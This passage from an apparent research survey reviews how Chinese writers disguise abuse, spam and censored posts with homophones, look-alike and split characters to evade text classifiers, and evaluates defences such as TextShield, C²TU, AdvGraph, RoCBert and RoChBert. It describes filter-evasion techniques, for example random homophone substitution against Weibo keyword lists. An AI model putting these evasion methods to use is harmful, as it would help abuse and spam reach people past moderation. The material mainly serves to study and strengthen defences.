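| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Users' disguised abuse caught | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.0% | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector (spelling corrector) | 84% | 50.6% | 83.0% |
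| Baidu's text corrector | 85% | 48.5% | 78.6% |
| Shape and sound vectors | 87% | 73.2% | 62.2% |
| Translation | 87% | 86.9% | 37.5% |
| Translation with shape and sound | 88% | 92.0% | 21.9% |

The full system cut the attack's success rate by about three-quarters without lowering accuracy on unaltered texts. Translation helped more than the added vectors, but using both worked best. Results were similar for pornography and for an LSTM classifier, with accuracy on unaltered texts falling by at most two percentage points.

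Homophones remained the hardest change to reverse. The translation model repaired over 60% of inserted symbols in the users' texts, but fewer than 20% of the homophones in abusive texts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. The classifier could still catch many of these texts because repairing one or two words was often enough.

The attack results probably overstate how well the defence works. The translation model was trained on the same kinds of change that the attack used. Half the training pairs also came from the datasets that supplied the test texts. With 20,000 texts and a million pairs, each text could appear in about 50 altered versions. Li and colleagues do not state whether they excluded the test texts, so the training data may have included some of the originals.

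The users' disguised texts are a more convincing test because people wrote them and the researchers collected them separately. However, all of them were harmful, and annotators had checked that the ordinary texts contained no disguised words. The experiments therefore do not show how often TextShield would flag a harmless homophone used as a joke or typed by mistake.

The results also date from 2020. The classifiers were small networks trained from scratch. The attack fooled the four commercial services in the comparison 81% to 94% of the time, but those services have presumably changed since. At the time, the researchers were adding TextShield to Alibaba's own filter. They did not test TextShield against an attacker with white-box access.

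### A homophone graph and a list of terms

TextShield's translation model can rewrite any part of a sentence, whereas C²TU, the method in *Breaking the Cloak!*, changes a word only if it sounds like a term on a list of known abusive words. C²TU needs no training of its own and works in two stages.

The first stage finds candidates. Ma and colleagues use a graph in which each character is a point and a line joins any two that sound alike. The program compares every sequence of characters in a comment with every listed term of the same length. If a line joins each character to its counterpart, the sequence becomes a candidate.

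This stage finds most disguises but also flags many harmless words. For example, it matches 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") to 杠精 (gàngjīng, a troll who argues for the sake of it) because the graph treats *gan* and *gang* as similar. On the ToxiCloakCN dataset, replacing every candidate wrongly changed 18.7% of all characters, and only 9.7% of the changes were correct.

In the second stage, a language model compares the sentence before and after each replacement. If X is the original sentence and X′ the version with the listed term, the score is

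D = log P(X) − log P(X′)

The program makes the replacement only if D is negative, meaning the new sentence is more probable. Suppose 房间很干净 ("The room is clean") is 1,000 times as probable as 房间很杠精 ("The room is a troll"). Then D = log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so the program leaves the review unchanged.

Most large language models predict each word only from the words before it, but comparing whole sentences lets D take the words on both sides into account. The probability of a word given the text on both sides is the probability of the complete sentence divided by that of the surrounding text. The surrounding text is the same for both versions, so its probability cancels out in the comparison.

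If several replacements have negative scores, the program makes only the replacement with the largest difference, then recalculates the scores for the rest. Each repaired word provides better context for judging the others. Ma and colleagues found that making all the replacements at once gave worse results.

They tested the method on homophone-disguised comments from ToxiCloakCN and on comments about race, gender and region from COLDataset, which they disguised themselves. The table gives F1 scores for restoring sentences. A sentence counts as restored only if the program corrected every disguised character and changed nothing else.

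| Method | ToxiCloakCN | COLDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing every candidate | 2.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.2% | 32.0% |
| Simple-CSC (spelling corrector) | 41.3% | 57.4% |
| C²TU with BERT | 58.5% | 82.6% |
| C²TU with Baichuan2-7B | 70.0% | 88.5% |

The language-model filter raised the share of correct changes on ToxiCloakCN from 9.7% to 90.4%, but lowered the share of disguised characters restored from 77.8% to 64.1%. Using a newer language model did not help, as Qwen3.5-7B scored 66.7% and the older Baichuan2-7B scored 70.0%.

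C²TU had a large advantage in this comparison because it used the same word list as the programs that disguised the comments, with corrections in the case of ToxiCloakCN. It started with nearly all the terms it had to find, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 received only a short instruction. The scores measure only restoration, not how many more harmful comments a filter would catch.

On a real platform, the list would be incomplete. If a new insult is missing from it, the first stage can't pass that word to the language model as a candidate. Disguises can also become words in their own right. Ma and colleagues say that people on social media now write 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") more often than 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), the word it originally disguised. They expect the list to become outdated faster than the graph, because slang changes quickly while pronunciation stays fairly stable.

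The graph can cover other kinds of similarity. With a graph of similar-looking characters instead, C²TU scored 94.9% on restoring sentences, compared with 67.9% for Simple-CSC. The method cannot restore split characters or emoji, because it compares sequences of equal length, one character at a time.

### Correcting typing errors

Existing Chinese spelling correctors seem suited to restoring the original text, since many typing errors, like many evasive substitutions, are homophones. Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *CSRP*, report an F1 score of 59.6% for correcting characters in CSCD, a collection of Weibo posts by native speakers, compared with 54.4% for GPT-4 and 25.5% for an older BERT corrector.

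Results vary widely with the type of text. The related model in *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (Tian and Zhou, 2025) scored 93.6% on legal sentences and 98.6% on medical ones, but 63.4% on SIGHAN15, a set of sentences by learners of Chinese. Its training data included material from the same legal and medical collections, which may explain the high scores. MacBERT, an older corrector, scored 83.1% on the learners' sentences but 16.1% on the legal ones and 20.6% on the medical ones.

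A corrector that works well on typing errors can fail almost completely on disguised text. Ma and colleagues trained a corrector called SCOPE, which scored 78.1% for correcting characters on an ordinary spelling dataset but 2.2% on ToxiCloakCN. Further training on disguised abuse raised its ToxiCloakCN score only to 11.7%.

One reason is that a spelling corrector does well to prefer common expressions, since someone who makes a typing error usually meant to write an ordinary word, but the insults people disguise seldom appear in newspapers or textbooks. In the TextShield experiments, the spelling correctors even mistook some undisguised abusive words for errors and changed them, which lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts.

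Disguised characters are also more frequent than ordinary spelling errors. The CSCD posts average one error in every two sentences, or roughly one in 115 characters, whereas the ToxiCloakCN comments that Ma and colleagues used contain about one disguised character in 40. Each disguised character therefore has less intact text around it to help correct it. The standard definition of the task also allows only one-for-one replacement, so it excludes split characters and full pinyin, which change the length of the text.

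A corrector's training data can lose sentences with sensitive content. Tian and colleagues used a commercial language model to explain the errors in their training sentences, and it refused sentences with such content. These refusals and ordinary data cleaning together removed only about 2% of the sentences, but a corrector for a content filter would need the sensitive ones.

Large language models also rewrite sentences that contain no error. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of 服务生 ("server"), which a model replaced with the more common 服务员 ("waiter"). In another case, a model changed the wrong character in 生学宴, a typing error for 升学宴 (a party for a student moving up to a higher school), and produced 生日宴 ("birthday party").

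Tian and colleagues address this with rewards during training. If a sentence is already correct, their model gains two points for leaving it alone and loses two for any change. If it contains errors, the reward depends on how much closer the model brings it to the correct version and how few unnecessary edits it makes. However, a model trained to leave normal sentences alone may also leave disguised text unchanged if it reads like normal Chinese.

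### When the restored text is wrong

All these methods can introduce words the writer never used. C²TU easily rejects "The room is a troll", but 他很干净 ("He is clean") is a harder case, because 他很杠精 ("He is such a troll") is also a plausible comment. If the language model scores the second version higher, the classifier receives a clear insult, with nothing to show that the restoration was wrong.

In one published example, Ma and colleagues disguised 女生 (*nǚshēng*, "girl") as 女省, and C²TU wrongly restored it as 女性 (*nǚxìng*, "woman"). The character 省 can be pronounced *shěng* or *xǐng*, which links it to both 生 and 性. This mistake was harmless, but the same ambiguity could turn an ordinary word into an abusive one.

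Such errors would matter more on a platform than in a test. On ToxiCloakCN, a dataset full of disguised characters, C²TU made about 17 correct changes and 1.8 wrong ones per 1,000 characters, a precision of about 90%. If disguised characters were 100 times rarer in everyday comments and the rate of wrong changes stayed the same, C²TU would make about 0.17 correct changes for every 1.8 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten changes would be mistakes. The actual rate of wrong changes in everyday comments could be higher or lower, but C²TU's precision on ToxiCloakCN does not indicate its precision on ordinary traffic.

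An operator can limit the damage by showing a moderator both the original text and the restored one. Ma and colleagues consider human review indispensable and want a person to check every text their method flags.

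## Defence by training on sound, shape and disguised examples

Developers can change the classifier instead of using a restoration program to change the text before classification. They can give the classifier information about how characters sound and look, or use adversarial training, which adds disguised texts with the correct labels to the training data. Some systems do both.

### Adding sound and shape to the input

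If a classifier received pinyin without tone marks as well as characters, 很 ("very") and 狠 ("ruthless") would both be entered as *hen*. Images of the characters would also show the parts they share. ChineseBERT, a 2021 version of BERT, takes both pronunciation and shape as input.

Liu and colleagues tested the same idea as a defence against Argot. They added either pinyin or glyph vectors to their character-based CNN for reviews, then attacked it with the matching kind of substitution. Pinyin vectors lowered the success rate of homophone substitutions from 70.1% to 65.4%, and glyph vectors lowered that of look-alike characters from 80.1% to 77.7%. Argot fooled ChineseBERT only about one percentage point less often than RoBERTa.

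The training data may explain part of this weak result. In ordinary reviews, 很 always comes with the same syllable, so the classifier gains little from using the pinyin. When 狠 replaces 很, the classifier receives the right syllable but still receives the misleading vector of a harsh word. Relying on sound alone would cause other errors, because 恨 ("hate") is also pronounced *hen*.

How much these defences help also depends on how freely the attacker can change the text. Argot queried the modified classifier and could keep any substitutes that still worked, including near-homophones with different pinyin, such as 省份 (shěngfèn) for 身份 (shēnfèn). Sound and shape vectors helped much more in the TextShield experiments, where the attacker could change only a few words per text.

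### A graph of similar characters

Li and colleagues proposed a defence called AdvGraph in their 2021 study of comments that passed the Baidu and NetEase filters. AdvGraph stores the similarities between characters in a graph, which it turns into additional input for the classifier. C²TU uses the same kind of graph to replace words.

The graph covers 3,000 common characters. Two characters are neighbours if their pinyin is the same or becomes the same when one letter is removed, as with *shen* and *sheng*. Each character also has lines to the ten characters that look most like it, according to an image-recognition network. Li and colleagues trained this network on 10,000 hand-labelled triplets, each consisting of a character x, a look-alike x⁺ and a dissimilar character x⁻. The training reduces the loss

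L = max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖² + α)

where h(x) is the list of numbers that the network produces for a picture of x, and α is a safety margin. Suppose α is 0.2 and the squared distance from 很 is 0.8 to 狠 and 0.9 to 花 ("flower"). The loss is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training moves 狠 closer or 花 further away. Once the distances are 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is zero.

A program called node2vec then gives every character a vector based on its position in the graph. It follows many short paths through the graph and assigns similar vectors to characters that often occur on the same paths. Two characters can therefore have similar vectors without being neighbours. If 很 is joined to 根 (gēn, "root") by shape and 根 to 更 (gèng, "more") by sound, the vectors of 很 and 更 also become more alike. This helps against writers who replace a character with a similar one and then replace the substitute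 in the same way. The classifier processes the graph vectors and ordinary word2vec vectors in separate networks, then joins the results.

Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph on film comments and on comments from the shopping site Taobao, half of which were spam. They also collected 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 negative film comments disguised by users. In a third test, they ran *TextBugger* against the whole defended system, with at most four changes per text. The table shows the results for an LSTM that processes text in both directions. The first two columns of figures give its accuracy on spam, and the last gives the attack's success rates on correctly labelled texts from the two tasks.

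| Defence | Ordinary texts | Users' disguised spam | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 61.8% | 76% |
| Spelling corrector | 88.6% | 74.3% | 72–74% |
| AdvGraph | 91.4% | 89.8% | 39–40% |

The spelling corrector raised accuracy on the users' texts by more than 12 points but barely hindered an attacker who could query it. AdvGraph helped in both tests. It had a larger effect than Argot's pinyin and glyph vectors, but this does not prove that a graph is the better representation, because the attacks and their limits differed. The users' texts were all spam or negative comments, so a classifier that treated any odd character as a sign of spam would have scored well on the spam messages.

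### Learning that a disguise keeps the meaning

AdvGraph gives a classifier information about similar characters but does not train it on disguised sentences. *RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) adds such sentences to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from general text. The model, developed largely at the Chinese internet company Tencent, also receives each character's pronunciation and a picture of it.

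A program first disguises each training sentence. It alters about 15% of the characters on average, which Su and colleagues found to be the highest share that did not hurt reading. The changes include homophones, look-alikes, split characters, synonyms, pinyin, symbols from other scripts, insertions, swaps and deletions. The program can change the same character more than once, so 比 can become *bi* and then *b1*. An altered character has a 70% chance of receiving one change, a 21% chance of two, and a 9% chance of more.

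The model then learns through a contrastive objective, which rewards it for giving a sentence and its disguised version similar vectors while keeping other sentences apart. For a sentence s with the disguised version s̃, the usual form of the loss is

L = −log [ e^(sim(s, s̃)/τ) / (e^(sim(s, s̃)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sim(s, sⱼ)/τ)) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The sum covers the other sentences sⱼ that the program processes at the same time, and τ is a constant that Su and colleagues set to 0.01. (The formula printed in their paper has a slightly different denominator, but their description matches this form.)

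Take the sentence 早餐很好吃, "The breakfast is very tasty", with these invented similarities:

| Compared with | Similarity before training | Similarity after training |
|---|---|---|
| 早餐狠好吃 (disguised version) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 早餐很难吃 ("The breakfast is awful") | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 房间很干净 ("The room is clean") | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Before training, the fraction is e⁸⁰ / (e⁸⁰ + e⁸² + e⁶⁰) ≈ 0.12, which gives a loss of about 2.1. After training, the fraction is about 0.993 and the loss falls to 0.007. The disguised sentence and the complaint each differ from the original by one character. The model has to learn that replacing 很 with 狠 does not change the meaning, while replacing 好 with 难 reverses it.

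Real training provides few such close comparisons, because the other sentences come from a huge general collection and are usually about something else. The disguises may also teach the model something false. If the program deletes 不 ("not") from 不好 ("bad"), leaving 好 ("good"), the model is still trained to treat the two as having the same meaning.

Su and colleagues tested the finished model on five language tasks. The table shows the accuracy of three models on product and hotel reviews, before and after attacks that could alter at most 20% of the text:

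| Attack | BERT-wwm | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.27% | 91.01% | 91.45% |
| RoCBert's own disguises | 59.28% | 60.07% | 81.62% |
| TextFooler | 63.22% | 65.73% | 83.11% |
| Argot | 44.52% | 47.78% | 68.40% |

Argot turned about 25% of RoCBert's correct labels into wrong ones, compared with 48% of ChineseBERT's. Both models receive information about characters' sound and shape, so much of the difference probably comes from RoCBert's training on disguised sentences. However, those sentences contained all five kinds of change that Argot uses, so the results show that RoCBert handled new combinations of familiar changes but not how it would handle other kinds of change.

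RoCBert also did best on harmful messages that people had written to an online chat service. About 90% of the 2,000 harmful messages were disguised, and Su and colleagues chose the 2,000 acceptable ones at random. Probably few of the acceptable messages were disguised, so a model could do well by learning that disguise itself indicates harm.

### Combining a graph with disguised examples

RoCBert's pre-training used two terabytes of text and 64 graphics processors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) developed the similarly named *RoChBert*, which needs fewer resources. It adds the defence during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model for a particular task. The two lead authors had also led the work on Argot and AdvGraph.

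RoChBert enlarges AdvGraph's graph to 7,707 characters and compares stroke order as well as images to find look-alikes. AdvGraph's image network can miss look-alikes such as 微 ("tiny") and 薇 (a plant), which share most of their strokes, because the component 艹 at the top of 薇 pushes the rest down.

Zhang and colleagues obtain disguised examples by attacking the model with its own training texts. Conventional adversarial training keeps only the final text that fools the model, but RoChBert also keeps the intermediate versions. In the search on the hotel review, 酒店干净，早餐号吃 was an intermediate version, and 酒店干静，早餐号吃 then changed the label. RoChBert would add both to the training data, labelled positive. Because each attack yields more examples, Zhang and colleagues needed to attack only 17% of the training reviews in one experiment with *TextBugger*.

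They tested the defence by attacking the defended model. The table gives success rates for *TextBugger* with homophones and look-alikes as substitutes. The first figure in each cell is for an attacker without limits, and the second is for one who may change at most 20% of the characters.

| Task | BERT | ChineseBERT | BERT with RoChBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and hotel reviews | 97.45%, 69.26% | 93.25%, 42.67% | 64.45%, 34.92% |
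| Film reviews | 78.75%, 60.19% | 92.20%, 59.37% | 36.36%, 29.22% |
| News articles | 58.43%, 43.21% | 69.80%, 36.23% | 9.66%, 9.10% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.84%, 35.95% | 73.78%, 35.27% | 48.99%, 24.21% |

ChineseBERT was easier to fool than ordinary BERT on three of the four tasks when the attacker had no limit. RoChBert lowered every attack success rate. It did so without sacrificing accuracy on unaltered texts in the first three tasks, as Zhang and colleagues report, but on the fourth, accuracy fell from 71.57% to 67.34%.

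They also tested the parts of RoChBert separately on film reviews:

| Defence added to BERT | No limit | At most 20% altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.75% | 60.19% |
| Graph | 71.53% | 50.32% |
| Disguised examples | 68.01% | 48.01% |
| Both, with the vectors simply joined | 73.16% | 19.36% |
| Full RoChBert | 36.36% | 29.22% |

The graph alone lowered the unlimited attack's success by only seven points, which is consistent with the small gains in Argot's defence tests. Training on disguised examples alone did slightly better. The full system adds network layers that combine a character's graph vector with its context, which helped greatly against an unlimited attacker. Against an attacker limited to 20% of the characters, simply joining the vectors worked better. The unlimited attacker could still fool that simpler version 73% of the time, but its successful attacks had to alter an average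 of 41% of the characters. The safer version therefore depends on how much disguise readers will tolerate.

Zhang and colleagues also trained RoChBert on examples from *TextBugger* and attacked it with PWWS, which chooses words differently. For news articles, the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 25.64% to 6.95% with the 20% limit, but only from 81.31% to 81.08% without the limit. PWWS used the same homophones and look-alikes as the training examples, although they call it an unknown attack. They did not test split characters, synonyms or inserted symbols, arguing that rules or ordinary adversarial training can deal with these.

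### Training on generated hostile comments

The disguised examples for RoCBert and RoChBert came from existing sentences. Kang and colleagues instead trained a detector on hostile comments from CITA, their generator of indirect and disguised abuse. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these comments and acceptable texts from public datasets. For comparison, they trained the same model on each of five public datasets and on a mixture of all five, with the same number of examples.

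Each of the five test sets contained 1,000 hostile and 500 acceptable texts. COLD covers offensive language, SWSR sexism, SCCD cyberbullying and ToxiCN several kinds of abuse, while CNTP consists of abuse disguised in eight ways. The table shows accuracy:

| Training data | COLD | SWSR | SCCD | CNTP | ToxiCN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD only | 94.33% | 85.47% | 60.87% | 50.93% | 72.67% | 72.85% |
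| ToxiCN only | 81.00% | 85.60% | 82.20% | 96.53% | 88.07% | 86.68% |
| Five public datasets | 90.80% | 90.60% | 84.93% | 98.53% | 89.27% | 90.83% |
| CITA comments | 88.80% | 91.33% | 93.73% | 94.53% | 91.47% | 91.97% |

The CITA-trained detector had the highest average, but its 1.14-point lead depends on SCCD. On the other four sets, it averaged 91.53%, compared with 92.30% for the detector trained on the public mixture. Kang and colleagues conclude that generated comments complement human-written data but cannot replace it.

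On CNTP, the set that most directly tests disguise, the CITA-trained detector made about 82 errors in 1,500 texts, while the one trained on the public mixture made 22. The comparison favours the mixture, which included training data from CNTP. But CITA also drew on CNTP indirectly, because the programs that disguised its comments were trained on CNTP.

The CNTP scores are also hard to interpret as evidence of understanding. The detector trained only on COLD did worse on CNTP than a program that called every text hostile, which would score 66.7%. The one trained only on ToxiCN scored 96.53%, perhaps because CNTP's disguised sentences are altered versions of sentences from ToxiCN. CNTP's acceptable texts are undisguised. A detector could therefore get most answers right by recognising familiar sentences or treating disguise as a sign of hostility.

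Accuracy also does not distinguish missed abuse from false alarms. An average of 91.97% leaves about 120 errors in 1,500 texts. The detector's false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if every error was missed abuse, to 24%, if every error was an acceptable text it flagged. Kang and colleagues do not report which kind of error was more common. They also did not attack the finished detector, so its resistance to someone who can query it is unknown.

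### Ten examples and overcorrection

Yang and colleagues, who created CNTP, did measure false alarms. They tried two inexpensive ways to improve GPT-4o-mini. First, they gave it instructions that included ten labelled examples of each type of change, with short explanations. Second, they fine-tuned it on 10, 20 or 40 examples. They tested both methods on split characters, pinyin initials and emoji. The last column shows the false positive rate on ordinary acceptable sentences.

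| Method | Split characters detected | Pinyin initials detected | Emoji detected | Acceptable sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.01% | 50.53% | 73.49% | 2.71% |
| Examples in the instructions | 87.13% | 92.46% | 88.36% | 3.99% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.13% | 98.64% | 95.07% | 30.59% |
| Fine-tuning on 20 examples | 97.90% | 98.81% | 97.03% | 32.80% |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 99.40% | 99.24% | 96.67% | 31.33% |

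Fine-tuning on just ten examples raised detection of split characters and pinyin initials above 98%, but the model then flagged nearly a third of acceptable sentences, which Yang and colleagues call overcorrection. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 comments, of which 20 are abuse with split characters and 980 are acceptable. The original model would catch 12 of the abusive comments and wrongly flag 27 acceptable ones. The fine-tuned model would catch all or nearly all of the abusive comments but wrongly flag 300 acceptable ones.

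The choice of examples may partly explain the high false positive rate. Yang and colleagues do not state how many of the fine-tuning examples were acceptable sentences. If none were, the model could fit all ten by answering "toxic" more often, without learning anything about disguise. More examples of the same kind would not correct this, and the rate did stay above 30% with 20 and 40 examples.

Native speakers checked the interpretations behind the models' answers to see whether the models had understood the disguised texts. Yang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's misinterpretation rate was 74% for split characters, 63% for pinyin initials and 43% for emoji. For the model given examples in its instructions, the rates were 73%, 60% and 30%. That model labelled one abusive sentence correctly even though it mistook the split form of 猴 ("monkey") for 狗 ("dog").

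The fine-tuned model also misread harmless wordplay. It flagged a comment whose writer used emoji to admire someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break. The model interpreted the admiring emoji as exaggeration and the joke as offensive.

Judging by the published percentages, these checks probably covered roughly 20 to 30 answers for each type of change, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. But even with samples this small, rates of 60% or more show that many correct labels did not come from reading the text correctly.

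Yang and colleagues obtained a better result by instructing GPT-4o-mini to look for signs of hostility, then try to recover the original wording, and then choose a label. This method detected 94% to 97% of the disguised abuse and flagged 3.15% of the acceptable sentences. Misinterpretations fell to 48% for split characters, 39% for pinyin initials and 13% for emoji. However, the instructions named the kinds of change that the test contained. None of these experiments included homophones, the change that nine language models had detected least often in the main CNTP test.

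### What a convincing defence test requires

Researchers should test a defence on types of change that were left out of its training. CNTP contains eight types, so they could train a detector on seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat this for each type. They would have to keep all versions of a sentence together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the detector could recognise a sentence it had already learned in another disguise. They could also test the detector on comments that real users wrote after the training data was complete, like those that Guo and colleagues collected from RedNote.

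Tests should also assume that the attacker knows about the defence. At a minimum, the attacker should be able to query the complete system, as in the tests of AdvGraph and RoChBert. A more determined attacker would look for changes that the defence does not cover. For example, AdvGraph joins single characters by sound and shape, so an attacker who knew this could split characters or use symbols missing from the graph. Researchers should report results at several perturbation rates, since RoChBert's two versions swapped rank when the perturbation limit changed.

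The third requirement is a set of harmless texts written in unusual ways, because a detector can have a low error rate on ordinary sentences and still flag every joke, typing error or dialect spelling. The harmless half of the RedNote collection would be suitable, as would the benign texts that Wang and colleagues provide in plain and disguised form in *SinoGlyphBench*.

Combining these materials would give harmful and harmless texts, each in plain and disguised form. CNTP has no disguised harmless texts, and the chat messages used to test RoCBert probably contain few. With all four groups, researchers could compare how often a detector flags plain harmless sentences such as 早餐很好吃 and disguised ones such as 早餐狠好吃, both of which praise the breakfast. If training makes it flag the disguised ones more often, the detector has learned to treat the altered spelling itself as a sign of harm.

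## What the results mean for the reliability of content filters

Argot fooled small review classifiers in about 98% of black-box attacks. A filter in use may miss a different share of harmful messages, because that share also depends on how many writers disguise their texts, how often they can try again, and how many texts the filter would have missed anyway.

### What each success rate counts

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if Argot finds a version that the classifier mislabels, however many queries that takes. In the invented hotel-review example, Argot tried 15 altered versions, and the classifier mislabeled only the last one. That review would count as a success, but a writer who picked one of the 15 at random would have had a one-in-15 chance of evading the classifier.

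For CITA, Kang and colleagues report a false negative rate, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. However, the rate applies to texts written to be hard to detect, including some that the detector would have missed even if they had not been disguised. It also counts each disguised version of a comment as a separate text.

For *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues report only the change that a disguise causes, not the rates before and after it. A rise of 6.1 percentage points could be from 5% to about 11% or from 60% to about 66%.

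A simple formula connects these measures. Let m be the share of harmful texts that a filter misses in plain form, d the share that writers disguise, and s the share of otherwise detectable texts that get through once disguised. If the filter still misses the texts it missed in plain form, then

miss rate = m + (1 − m) × d × s

A filter's miss rate depends on both the attack success rate and the share of harmful writers who use the disguise. Suppose a filter misses 20% of plain harmful texts, and the disguise has a 90% success rate on the texts the filter would otherwise catch. If every harmful writer uses the disguise, the miss rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 92%. If one in ten uses it, the miss rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 27.2%.

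If a filter misses 80% of undisguised harmful texts, even a perfect disguise could raise its miss rate by only 20 percentage points. The formula is an approximation, because disguising a harmful text sometimes makes a model flag it when it had missed the undisguised version.

### An illustration with one million messages

Suppose a platform receives one million messages, of which 1% are harmful, and every writer uses a disguise, including the harmless ones. The average rises in *SinoGlyphBench* were 6.1 points for false negatives and 4.7 points for false positives. Applied to this platform, they give:

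- 10,000 harmful messages × 0.061 = 610 additional misses
- 990,000 acceptable messages × 0.047 = 46,530 additional wrong flags

Acceptable messages are 99 times as common as unacceptable ones, so the filter makes about 76 new wrong flags for every new miss, even though the false positive rate rose less than the miss rate. Wang and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals would give 490 to 730 additional misses and 33,660 to 60,390 additional wrong flags.

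It is unrealistic to assume that everyone uses a disguise. People with something to hide have a reason to alter their spelling, while most other people do so only as a joke or by mistake. The next table varies the two shares separately:

| Harmful messages disguised | Acceptable messages disguised | Additional misses | Additional wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 610 | 46,530 |
| 100% | 10% | 610 | 4,653 |
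| 100% | 1% | 610 | 465 |
| 10% | 1% | 61 | 465 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 61 | 47 |

If all harmful messages are disguised, disguise adds as many misses as false alarms when about 1.3% of acceptable messages are disguised too (610 / 46,530). Below that share, it adds more misses than false alarms. An operator therefore needs to know how often ordinary users write this way, which the attack studies do not measure.

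The rise may also be smaller than 4.7 points for everyday messages. Wang and colleagues took their texts from collections built to study abuse, so the acceptable ones include quoted insults and replies to hostile comments. They also count a text as acceptable if it is too vague to judge. A misspelled message about an everyday topic, such as breakfast, is probably less likely than these texts to trigger a filter.

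These figures come on top of the errors a filter already makes. At GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate of 2.7% in the CNTP tests, this platform would have about 27,000 wrong flags even if no one disguised any text.

### The Weibo experiment

When a filter wrongly flags a text, someone has to spend time checking it or dealing with complaints. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tried to make this take as much of a censor's time as possible. They targeted keyword lists rather than trained classifiers.

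A censor can easily add a popular homophone to a keyword list, so the researchers' program randomly chose a different one each time from combinations of common characters with the same syllables. Because the characters are common, many of these combinations also occur by chance in unrelated posts, which a censor would block too by blocking the combinations.

The researchers collected 4,441 censored posts from Freeweibo, a website that republishes posts deleted from Weibo. They compared these with 11.7 million public posts to infer 422 censored keywords, then selected 608 censored posts with different combinations of keywords. They posted the original and an altered version of each from 12 new accounts and monitored the posts for 48 hours.

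| Outcome | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Later removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Later disappeared with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

The altered posts were somewhat more likely to appear at all, but the difference after 48 hours was not statistically significant. More than half of the originals also survived, although Weibo had censored all of them before. The researchers suggest that the censors paid less attention to new accounts without followers and to events that were no longer in the news.

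The study's main result is that altered posts stayed online three times as long as the originals, an average of 3.9 hours compared with 1.3. These averages cover only posts that Weibo removed individually, which excludes 195 of the 226 originals that disappeared, because those vanished along with their accounts. The threefold difference is therefore based on 177 altered posts and only 31 originals, and may not hold for the rest.

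### Whether readers understood the posts

The researchers also paid 22 native speakers to read the 608 altered posts, with three people reading each one. The readers reported difficulty in 52 of 1,824 readings (2.9%). For 605 of the posts, at least two of the three readers had no difficulty.

However, they identified all the original keywords in 29.6% of readings, and at least half of them in 59.8%. They may have understood the general subject without knowing which person or event a post referred to. The instructions had also told them to expect homophones. But many posts were about old news, and the original writers' followers would probably have recognised more of the references.

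### The cost of checking homophones

To estimate the censor's extra work, the researchers counted how often their homophones occurred in ordinary posts. They found an average of 5,510 matches per keyword in their sample, or about 47,000 a day when scaled up to Weibo's estimated 100 million daily posts. At 50 posts a minute, a reviewer would need more than 15 hours to check one day's matches for a single keyword. All 422 keywords would produce nearly 20 million matches a day, about a fifth of all posts.

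According to the formula in the paper, 47,000 posts a day is the average for a single homophone. The program generated about 20 homophones for each keyword, so checking the posts for all of them would take roughly 20 times as long, or more than 300 hours a day per keyword. The estimate also allows a reviewer only 1.2 seconds per post, and homophones slow readers down even when they understand the text.

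But a censor today would not need people to check every match. C²TU, a restoration method that combines a homophone graph with a language model, automatically rejects most accidental matches. The 15-hour estimate therefore applies to a defence that relies on keyword lists and human reviewers. A language model would replace much of the reviewers' work with computing, though it would still wrongly flag some accidental matches.

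### Altered spam

According to Liu and colleagues, criminals who advertise illegal services by text message and email routinely change their wording to get past filters, but researchers have paid little attention to how they do it.

The available evidence shows that users disguise spam, but not how often. For their AdvGraph tests, Li and colleagues chose 1,000 Taobao spam messages that users had disguised, so this sample cannot show what share of Taobao's spam is disguised. About 90% of the harmful chat messages in the RoCBert tests contained disguises, but the share may differ on other services.

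Argot's 30% success rate against Baidu's filter does not measure how many of the estimated 40 million spam text messages sent in China each day get through. Applying the rate to that total gives 12 million, but this assumes that spammers alter every message as effectively as Argot does and that text messages pass through Baidu's moderation service.

A low success rate can still be worthwhile for a spammer, because sending another version takes little effort. If each version had an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one of five would get through 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice, the chances are not independent, since a filter that blocks one version may also block the others. A platform can also detect repeated attempts without analysing what the text means.

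### Account checks, user reports and human review

Most platforms do not rely on a text filter alone. They can also limit new accounts, look for many similar messages from one sender, let users report posts, and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. In the Weibo experiment, closing accounts removed 195 of the original posts, more than six times as many as individual deletion did, which suggests that measures beyond the text filter can matter a lot.

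Account checks can work against any disguise because they don't depend on the wording. But closing an account also removes its acceptable posts, and the owner may have no way to recover the account. Weibo froze two of the researchers' accounts and asked for a phone number, but every time they tried to provide one, they got a message that the system was busy.

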